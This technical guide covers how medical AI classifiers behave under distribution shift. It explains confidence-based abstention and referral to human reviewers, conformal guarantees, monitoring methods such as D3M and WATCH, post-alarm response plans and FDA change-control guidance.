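| The team has a large pretrained model and broad, real source data | Use source-only fine-tuning | Accuracy on a labeled target sample |
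| The team can label a few hundred target cases | Fine-tune on them, then try adding UDA | Whether UDA improves on the labels alone |
| The source data are synthetic or narrow, and target labels are scarce | Self-train offline with a slow teacher | New errors in each class, compared with the original model |
| Pretraining covered this kind of image poorly, and unlabeled images are plentiful | Continue pretraining on them, then fine-tune on source labels | The same model without the extra pretraining |
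| The deployed model must be small | Train it on target images labeled by a large model | The large model's accuracy on the target, especially for rare classes |
| Conditions change within minutes, and errors are cheap and reversible | Consider test-time adaptation with a frozen teacher or regular resets | Long streams, small batches and one-class runs |
| Conditions change within minutes, and errors can hurt people | Keep the weights frozen; hand over doubtful cases | Whether the frozen model and the fallback can cope with the worst conditions |

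## Setting a rule for when the system should abstain

A system that hands doubtful cases to a person needs a rule for identifying them. Under the most common rule, the system answers when a confidence score reaches a threshold and refers the case otherwise. For a tumor detector, the simplest score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. This rule doesn't change the model's weights, so a team can add it to a frozen model.

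### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk as well. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. For 1,000 hypothetical cases, three points on the curve might be:

| Threshold | Cases answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
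|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 100% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 27 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1% |

This model is 94 percent accurate. If its score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 94 percent of cases without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from that ideal the selective classification gap. At 90 percent coverage, this model's gap is 3 percentage points.

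*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the rule. A team can cap selective risk and have the system answer as many cases as the cap allows, or fix coverage and have the system make as few errors as possible. A cap is better where errors can hurt people. Fixed coverage keeps referrals within what reviewers can handle, but it doesn't limit the error rate.

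### Setting the threshold from labeled data

The error rate in a labeled sample can fall below the limit by luck, so the threshold needs a margin. If the true error rate on answered cases were b, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors among m answered cases would be

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The value of b that makes this chance 5 percent is an upper limit on the error rate, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the error rate is at most 1 percent, a team can allow:

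- no errors among 299 answered cases;
- 4 errors among 1,000 (0.4 percent);
- 65 errors among 8,000 (0.8 percent).

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one meets the error limit only by luck. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) therefore divide the allowed chance of failure among the thresholds they try. They tested this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 cases to choose the threshold and 5,000 to test it. With a 1 percent limit on errors, the model answered 79 percent of the test cases and got 0.92 percent of those answers wrong.

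They set the chance of failure at 0.1 percent, but their margin looks too small for that. In the first half of the data, the model made about 31 errors on 3,900 answered cases. For those counts, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.3 percent on the error rate, even if they had tried only one threshold. A simpler procedure is to choose the threshold on one labeled sample and apply the formula once, to a second sample.

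A limit on all errors can also allow too many of the worst ones. If 8,000 answered cases include 300 with tumors, a 1 percent limit allows 80 errors, and all 80 could be missed tumors. The team should set a separate limit on the share of tumors that the system misses.

### How a shift breaks the threshold

Suppose a detector with a valid threshold receives 10,000 cases before a shift and 10,000 after it:

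| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Selective risk | 1% | 4% |
| Errors among answered cases | 80 | 280 |
| Cases referred | 2,000 | 3,000 |

After the shift, the system makes three and a half times as many errors, because the model's confidence has fallen by less than its accuracy. Referrals also rise by half, which may make the system appear to be handling the shift safely.

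Raising the threshold may not help. Suppose the model is more than 99 percent confident in 3,000 of the 7,000 cases it answered. If those 3,000 include 30 errors, raising the threshold to 99 percent restores the 1 percent error rate, although the system then refers 7,000 cases. If they include 120 errors, the error rate stays at 4 percent. The team needs labels from the new setting to find out which is true, since label-free estimates such as ATC rely on the same confidence scores.

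### Comparing confidence scores

In an early study of this problem, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model on questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mix of similar questions and questions from another source, such as news or trivia. When the model gave an answer a probability of 60 percent, it was right about 80 percent of the time on familiar questions but only 45 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones. A single probability threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

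Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether an answer was right. Its inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the question-answering model's five highest probabilities. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80 percent accuracy.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest probability (softmax confidence) | 48.2% |
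| Error predictor trained on familiar questions | 53.7% |
| Error predictor trained on familiar questions and a third source | 56.1% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% |
| Error predictor that also uses the dropout runs | 60.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run, which imitates an ensemble of networks. Averaging the runs worked well, but using the variation between them as the score reduced coverage to 24.5 percent. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv also got poor results with this score. At 60 percent coverage, its error rate was above 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for softmax confidence.

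Examples of a shift improved the error predictor even though they came from a different source than the test questions. When labeled questions from the test source itself were available, however, training the question-answering model on them and using its softmax confidence worked better. Refusing every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, because the model answered 40 to 50 percent of them correctly on most of the datasets.

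Distance from the training data has a similar weakness, since a model can be right about unusual cases. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, argue that the ideal score is

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c and p_w are the densities of cases that the model classifies correctly and wrongly. To approximate it, they compare a new case's distance from training cases that the model got right with its distance from those it got wrong. Their test sets combine familiar and shifted data. In the table, 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. The test sets differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

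| Score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | Language model, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Gap between the two highest raw class scores | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Distance from nearest training cases | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Distance from right versus wrong training cases | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Gap and right-versus-wrong distance combined | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

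The gap between the two highest raw scores takes almost no extra computation and did well on images, so it is a good first alternative to softmax confidence. The combined score did better, but it relies on the model's errors on the source data, which may not resemble its errors at a new hospital.

Recalibrating the probabilities is less useful for ranking cases by confidence. Temperature scaling recalibrates them by dividing the raw class scores by a constant chosen on labeled data. With two classes, this never changes the ranking, so the system answers the same cases at any given coverage. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but barely reduced the selective classification gap.

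In the same experiment, an ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging their predictions changes the ranking. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports that ensemble uncertainty still identified likely errors when models trained on one CAMELYON cohort were tested on another, but that a single model's uncertainty may not be enough. An ensemble of large models takes a lot of compute, but a team can instead train several small classifiers on the features of one frozen foundation model.

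### Foundation and language models under shift

Better pretraining has not removed the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the features of 16 frozen image encoders, many of them pretrained on satellite images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent under medium cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest cloud. The accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10 percent of cases shrank to about zero.

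Part of that decline is arithmetic, because when a model is right 15 percent of the time, removing 10 percent of cases raises accuracy by less than 2 points even if all of them are errors. The risk-coverage curves are better evidence. On the scale of the previous table, their averages are roughly 0.26 on clear images, 0.5 under medium cloud and 0.7 under the heaviest cloud. Confidence therefore still contained some information about errors under cloud, but much less than on clear images.

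None of the standard corrections Lehmann and colleagues tried solved this. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images left calibration error under medium cloud almost unchanged, at 0.40 for the encoders pretrained on satellite images. Ensembles of small classifiers helped somewhat at medium severity but made one encoder's calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which is designed to represent uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The tests used synthetic damage and frozen encoders, so real shifts or full fine-tuning could give different results.

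Natural shifts between hospitals can cause similar failures. On Camelyon17, Rabanser and Papernot found that abstention was further from ideal at the unseen hospital. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, found that such failures depend on how well the classifier transfers. Koyun tested eight foundation models, seven of them trained for pathology, across pairs of hospitals and across pathology tasks. When AUC on the target was below about 0.85, adding source labels made the target probabilities less accurate in 86 to 88 percent of combinations. Above 0.85, this happened in only 1 to 8 percent. A temperature fitted to the source also did harm when transfer failed. A team should therefore confirm that the model works reasonably well on target cases before relying on its confidence.

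Developers can make a language model abstain by setting a threshold on a separate score or by training the model to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes the apparent advantage of abstention training largely to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. A fair comparison therefore also requires measuring each model's accuracy when it answers every question.

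A model can also remain confident when the evidence is incomplete. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a third as many video frames and found that its confidence changed only modestly. A sensible precaution is to check the input directly, for example by referring every out-of-focus slide, however confident the model is.

### What conformal methods guarantee

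Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of possible labels. A simple version works as follows:

1. For each of n labeled calibration cases, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true label.
2. Sort these values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, list every label whose value is at most q.
4. Answer if the list has exactly one label, and refer the case otherwise.

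With α = 1 percent, the list contains the true label at least 99 percent of the time on average. This holds for any model if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A random sample from one unchanging hospital meets this condition.

The guarantee covers all cases, not just those the system answers. Out of 10,000 lists, about 100 may miss the true label. If all 100 are single-label lists, selective risk is 1.25 percent when the system answers 8,000 cases and 10 percent when it answers only 1,000. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that conformal risk control extends the guarantee to the expected value of other losses. A team could use it to cap wrong answers as a share of all incoming cases, but capping selective risk itself requires a method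 such as the binomial formula.

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the lists miss the true label for 1 percent of cases from scanner A and 11 percent from scanner B. If 90 percent of calibration cases come from scanner A, the overall miss rate is 2 percent. At a hospital that uses the scanners equally, it is 6 percent.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction that weights each calibration case by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the target density to the source density. In the example, each case from scanner A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each case from scanner B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Recomputing the cutoff with these weights restores the guarantee, but *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that it also makes the result less stable. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 weighted calibration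 cases provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

The corrected guarantee is exact only if the team knows the weights, according to *KMM-CP* (2026), but in practice they have to be estimated. The calibration data must also include every kind of input found in the target, because no weight can make up for a scanner with no calibration cases. The guarantee also fails if the labeling rule changes. Even when all these conditions hold, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so a team's one sample may do worse.

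In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested a model that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, the model made 14 errors. With conformal prediction at 99.9 percent confidence, it made one error but flagged 175 biopsies (22 percent) for human review.

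On slides from a new scanner or laboratory, the error rate exceeded the limit the method was meant to guarantee. Olsson and colleagues could detect the difference with 10 to 49 labeled slides, depending on the dataset. The method did better on 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, reducing errors from 44 to 3, but it flagged 80 percent of the biopsies.

### Unequal effects on groups of patients

Abstention can raise average accuracy while helping some groups much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the system answered only the half of cases it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst, so the gap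 between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Abstention lowers accuracy for some groups. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 100 patients in a group and wrong about 60. If the threshold removes 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, accuracy on the remaining 60 patients falls from 40 to 33 percent. Jones and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall this way on a set of face photographs.

The model's task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then miss the fluid, with high confidence, in patients who have no tube, who are the patients most likely to need a diagnosis.

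Lowering the threshold for all groups does not fix this. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they first trained the model to have similar accuracy across groups. That training requires group labels, as does reporting coverage and selective risk for each group.

### Referral to human reviewers

The error rate that matters to patients is that of the whole system:

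total error = (coverage × selective risk) + (share referred × reviewers' error rate).

In the earlier example, suppose reviewers get 2 percent of referred cases wrong. Before the shift, the system makes 80 errors and the reviewers make 40, for a total of 120. After the shift, reviewers have 50 percent more cases. If they rush and their error rate rises to 5 percent, they make 150 errors and the system makes 280, for a total of 430. The team should therefore plan for the number of referrals expected after a shift and decide in advance which cases can wait.

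Reviewers may also defer to the model. Suppose its suggestions are wrong for 30 percent of referred cases, and reviewers accept a fifth of the suggestions without checking them. Even if they get only 2 percent of the other cases wrong, their overall error rate is 7.6 percent. Reviewers are less likely to defer if they record their own judgment before they see the model's suggestion. Adding some cases with known answers makes the risk measurable.

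*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes an AI system used in routine breast-cancer screening in Germany. The system tagged 56.7 percent of 461,818 examinations as normal. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they had judged an examination normal but the AI found it highly suspicious. Among the 260,739 examinations in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

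The radiologists also corrected the AI. Of the examinations it had tagged as normal, they sent 8,032 for further evaluation, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. A program that skipped human reading of these examinations would have missed those cancers but avoided about 400 evaluations for each one found. The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, so they did not simply follow the AI, but these counts do not show how often they were right to reject one. The AI tagged 59.4 percent of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3 percent in the control group. The study attributes this difference to radiologists' reading behavior, so comparing the groups directly could mislead.

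A system that refers fewer examinations to radiologists saves them more work but can miss more cancers. According to *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, earlier triage studies found that large cuts in radiologists' workload might reduce sensitivity unacceptably.

### When abstention is no remedy

A threshold cannot catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the labeling rule changes, for example, the model will be as confident as before, even on inputs it now gets wrong.

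Abstention also requires a safe fallback. If a model abstains on a slide, a pathologist can usually examine it later that day, but in a hospital with no pathologist available, a referral may only delay the diagnosis. A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 150 meters in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over, so it needs a way to slow down or stop safely without the driver, and it must recognize the problem early enough to do so.

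The safe rule may be to refer everything when the shift is large enough. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that any guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the shift or permission to abstain. For Targets A and B, where the same pink patches have opposite labels, the detector can avoid errors only by abstaining on every pink patch. The hospital then gets no benefit from the detector until the team labels some of the hospital's slides.

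## Monitoring for harmful shift and responding to it

A detector that works well at launch can get worse months later, when the hospital buys a new scanner, updates its software or starts to see different patients. The team monitoring it needs to know whether the inputs have changed and whether the error rate has risen above the limit the team agreed to accept. A shift is harmful only if it pushes the error rate above that limit. Checking whether the inputs have changed is much easier because it requires no labels, but a change in the inputs is weak evidence that the error rate has risen.

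### Changed inputs and increased error

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, from age alone. Three things could happen after launch:

- More young adults arrive. The training data included many of them, and their risk is low and easy to predict, so error doesn't rise.
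- The patients become much older than those in the training data, and error rises.
- A new strain of microbe makes sepsis more common in children. The patients' ages stay the same, but error rises.

A test that compares the ages of new patients with those in the training data raises an alarm in the first two cases but misses the third, which is concept shift.

Large samples make false alarms more likely. No pathologist would notice if average image brightness changed by a twentieth of its standard deviation. But a standard test comparing 10,000 images from before the change with 10,000 from after it would flag the change, because a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

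Monitoring the model's outputs instead has similar problems. In the German breast-screening program described earlier, the share of examinations that the AI tagged as normal differed between the two groups, apparently because of how radiologists worked. With over 200,000 examinations in each group, any test would flag that difference. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that engineers often rely on measures of changed or faulty data, even though these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

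A change in how the model uses its inputs is a somewhat more relevant signal. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) compares how much each feature contributes to predictions on old and new data, and reports that this is more sensitive to changes in model behavior than comparing the data directly. Without labels, this method still can't reveal a change in the labeling rule, so a team should label some cases whenever a label-free monitor raises an alarm.

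### How many labels to collect

Suppose the detector's error rate was 5 percent at launch, and the team wants to know if it reaches 10 percent. The number of random labeled cases it needs is about

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10. Setting z_α = 1.645 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and z_β = 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The result is about 150 labels, or three weeks' work for a pathologist who labels 50 cases a week. Smaller rises take much longer to detect:

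| Error rises from 5% to | Labels needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 45 | 1 week |
| 10% | about 150 | 3 weeks |
| 7% | about 820 | 16 weeks |

Among 150 cases, the team should expect seven or eight errors if the error rate hasn't changed and 15 if it has doubled. An alarm set at 12 errors has a 7 percent chance of going off when the rate hasn't changed and an 83 percent chance of going off when it has doubled. Setting the alarm at 13 lowers these chances to 4 and 75 percent. Meeting both original targets exactly takes somewhat more than 150 labels.

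The right number of labels per week depends on how much harm a delay causes. If the detector handles 2,000 cases a week, a rise in its error rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 100 errors a week, or 300 during the three weeks it takes to collect the labels. Labeling 100 cases a week would cut that to 150. A hospital might well pay for the extra labels if the errors are missed cancers, but not if they are false alarms that a pathologist quickly corrects.

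The sample has to include cases that the system answered on its own. Pathologists already label the cases that the system refers to them, but those are only the cases the model was unsure about, so their labels cannot reveal a rise in confident errors.

A rise in missed tumors takes longer to detect than a rise in overall errors. The team needs about 70 labeled tumor patches to notice a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent. If 5 percent of patches contain tumor, labeling 50 random patches a week yields two or three tumor patches, so collecting 70 would take more than six months. The team can shorten this by labeling a larger share of flagged patches and weighting the results, as in an audit before launch.

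### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a team that runs three-week tests back to back will run 17 in a year and have a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Running ten tests a year at 0.5 percent each keeps the yearly chance below 5 percent, but each test then needs about 265 labels, which takes more than five weeks.

A sequential test lets the team check after every label without using up its allowance for false alarms. A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1:

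1. After each error, multiply the score by 2, because an error is twice as likely at a 10 percent error rate as at 5 percent.
2. After each correct answer, multiply it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

At a 5 percent error rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 1 in 20 chance that the score reaches 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the error rate is 10 percent from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 160 labels on average.

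This test is slow to detect harm after a period of good performance, because good performance drives the score down. After 20 weeks at a 5 percent error rate, the score has typically fallen below one ten-millionth. If the error rate then doubles, the score takes about 16 weeks to get back to 1. Teams can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls lower. They then lose the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm and instead control the average time between false alarms, which is usually more useful for a system that will run for years.

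### Four recent methods

Four recent methods are designed to detect harmful shifts sooner, with fewer labels, or with more information about the cause. The papers tested all four on stored data, so nobody knows yet how much work their alarms would create in a live hospital.

| Method | New labels needed | False-alarm control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | None | For each check separately | Misses a changed labeling rule |
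| WATCH | One for each case it monitors | Over the whole run | No allowance for a small, acceptable rise in error |
| Prediction-powered risk monitoring | A small random sample | Over the whole run | Slow after a long period of good performance |
| Counterfactual model testing | None, but needs old labeled data and pipeline records | For each check separately | Misses unrecorded faults and concept shift |

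### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, proposed D3M, short for disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring. Source data usually leave room for several slightly different classifiers that all fit well. On familiar cases those classifiers mostly agree, and on cases the model is likely to get wrong they tend to disagree. D3M uses this as follows:

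1. Train a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible class scores for each case instead of a single set.
2. Draw many groups of, say, 20 cases from held-out source data. For each group, sample many sets of plausible predictions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers.
3. During deployment, do the same with 20 unlabeled cases. Raise an alarm if the result is higher than in 90 percent of the source groups.

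D3M monitors a model with little computation and without storing source data on the device, so it could run on a scanner or in a car.

The table shows how often several methods detected a real drop in accuracy. Detectron also measures disagreement but has to train more models during deployment, using source data. The other two methods look for changes in the model's outputs or uncertainty.

| Method | Camelyon17, 10 cases | Camelyon17, 20 cases | Camelyon17, 50 cases | Heart disease, 50 cases |
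|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 69% |
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| Black-box shift detection | 16% | 38% | 87% | 46% |
| Deep ensemble | 14% | 26% | 82% | 64% |

D3M's detection of a new hospital from ten unlabeled patches is impressive, but its detection rate on the heart-disease data varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M needs careful tuning.

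To test whether D3M also ignores harmless shifts, the researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients in general internal medicine would die within 14 days. They then ran the monitor on records from each later half-year. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell and D3M detected it. Of the four papers' tests, this one is the closest to monitoring a real hospital, although it used past records.

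The false-alarm rate is the chance that a single check raises an alarm when nothing has shifted, so a team that checks weekly at the 10 percent level should expect about five false alarms a year. D3M's guarantees for shifted data depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. D3M would give the same result at Targets A and B, two hospitals where the same pink patches have opposite labels.

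### WATCH

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to tolerate mild covariate shift but raise an alarm over concept shift or extreme covariate shift. It requires the true label of each case it monitors:

1. Compute how wrong the model was on the new case.
2. Find the share p of earlier labeled cases on which it was more wrong. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
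3. Multiply a running score by a factor such as 1 − (p − 0.5), which is above 1 when p is small. The test can also bet on large values of p, or not bet.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches a limit c. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever doing so is at most 1/c.

With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. If every new case had p = 0.1, the score would grow by a factor of 1.4 each time and pass 100 after 14 cases.

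To tolerate mild shifts, WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. When that test detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and weights the earlier cases accordingly in step 2. If more young adults arrive, for example, WATCH mostly compares them with earlier young adults. The two tests also help identify the cause of a shift. An alarm from both suggests covariate shift too severe for reweighting, while an alarm from the main test alone suggests concept shift.

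On medical-spending data, the researchers introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. A standard version of the test raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On small photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm under mild and moderate changes, but it did raise one when about 70 percent of the images had the most severe change.

They also measured how many labeled cases each method needed to detect concept shift, compared with an earlier sequential test that tracks a model's error directly:

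| Data | WATCH | Earlier test | WATCH with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 |

At 50 labels a week, the difference on medical spending is about two weeks versus almost 11 weeks. The version with restarts allows one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average, or about one every eight years at that rate.

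WATCH's guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are correct, so a poor estimate can cause an alarm even if the model is working well. Its main test looks for any change in the pattern of errors, and a team can't set it to ignore a rise in errors from 5 to 6 percent. The theorem behind the method originally left out an assumption about how new cases may depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues have corrected this and report that it doesn't affect their experiments.

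### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A team with few labels can also use prediction-powered inference for monitoring, with a second model judging the unlabeled cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the deployed model's error as

The deployed model's error can be estimated by taking its error on unlabeled cases, as judged by a second model, then adding its true error on labeled cases and subtracting its error on those labeled cases as judged by the second model.

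If those three figures are 8, 12 and 9 percent, the estimate is 11 percent. The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor. The method uses past data to set how much weight that model gets.

The monitor computes a lower limit on the average error since launch. With high probability, this limit holds at every time step, whatever the kind of shift, provided that the labeled and unlabeled cases are both random samples of current cases. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error plus an agreed tolerance, so unlike WATCH, it directly tests for harmful shift.

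In the experiments, each time step supplied one labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm could be as high as 25 percent.

| Task | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with growing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

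The unlabeled cases reduced the delay by 20 percent on the first task and 12 percent on the second. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm on the photographs during the experiment. Better second models led to earlier alarms. On the language task, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, compared with step 509 with a small open model.

These gains are worth having if a second model is already available, but averaging over the whole period since launch matters more. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent for a year and then jumps to 15 percent. If the team tolerates a rise of 5 points, the average takes another year to reach the 10 percent limit, even if the team labels every case. A team should restart the average regularly, for example every quarter, and divide its allowance for false alarms among the restarts.

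### Counterfactual model testing

None of these three methods shows whether the world has changed or only the data describing it. Leest and colleagues study a music-streaming company that predicts which subscribers will leave. If customers start to listen less, more of them will leave. If a database fault replaces listening records with zeros, the inputs look much the same as when customers listen less, but customers are no more likely to leave than before.

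The two cases require different methods of estimating the model's performance. One standard method reweights old labeled data to match the new inputs and assumes that the population has changed. Another, optimal transport, matches new inputs to old ones and reuses the old labels, assuming that only the recording has changed. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score.

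| What changed | Estimate: no change | Estimate: population changed | Estimate: recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, assuming either cause alone was worse than assuming that nothing had happened. Counterfactual testing recreates both changes on old data:

1. Record how the pipeline produced each input, such as whether a database lookup succeeded and how old the data were.
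2. Find what has changed, for example that 60 percent of customers' ages are now missing.
3. Take old cases with known labels and introduce the same fault, here by removing 60 percent of the ages.
4. Reweight those cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect.
5. Run the model on them and measure its performance. Then repeat without the fault to see how much a repair would help.

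With missing data in the subscriber task, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. The method was usually but not always the best across the datasets. It assumes that the team has identified the faults and that, apart from those faults, the outcome depends on the inputs as before.

Leest and colleagues then simulated 12 weeks of monitoring in which five faults occurred and labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failed lookup affected many customers, but fixing it would have helped little. A less noticeable error in payment types did the most damage. In week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance that occurred as the share of customers who left nearly doubled. The monitor tested each of the five parts of the pipeline every week at the 10 percent significance level, which could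 produce about six false flags over the 12 weeks even if nothing had changed.

A pathology team could apply the same idea when new scanner software compresses images more heavily. Within a day, the team could compress its old labeled slides the same way and measure the detector's accuracy on them. However, the experiments covered only tabular data, and recreating a change in staining would be much harder.

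### What to do after an alarm

The team should write its response plan before launch and name someone with the authority to switch the system off. If the alarm follows a model update, that person should first restore the previous version, provided it was working well under current conditions. Otherwise, a sensible order is:

1. **Check the pipeline, within hours.** Run a fixed set of stored images through the whole system and compare the outputs with saved ones. If they differ, the software has changed. Rescan a few physical slides to test the scanner in the same way.
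2. **Restrict use.** If the problem seems limited to one scanner or group of patients, stop using the model there. If nobody can tell how far it extends and errors could hurt people, stop using it everywhere until someone can.
3. **Refer more cases to people.** This buys time only if the model's doubtful cases still include most of its errors and reviewers can handle the extra work.
4. **Collect labels.** Label a random sample from the affected group to confirm the rise and find its cause. Include cases from before the alarm, so that the team can estimate when the problem started and which patients need a second look.
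5. **Fix the cause.** Repair a broken pipeline, and correct the probabilities if only the class frequencies have changed. Retrain when the patients or images have really changed. A team that retrains on faulty data will teach the model to expect the fault, and the model may fail again after the repair.
6. **Validate, release and restart.** Put the new version through the same release checks as an adapted model, then measure a new baseline error rate for the monitor.

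Missing an alarm and overreacting to one can both do harm, so the response should match the strength of the evidence. An alarm from an input test or D3M might lead to labeling 50 extra examples that week, while one from a sequential test on true labels might justify restricting the model's use immediately. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log D3M's alerts and that the people who oversee their models review them regularly.

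### Rules on monitoring and updates in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for some model changes in advance. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and release them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. An earlier version of the guidance divides the method for making changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

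A company could therefore plan to retrain its tumor detector on slides from new scanners, if it specifies the data and tests in advance. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission, and the guidance explains when, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

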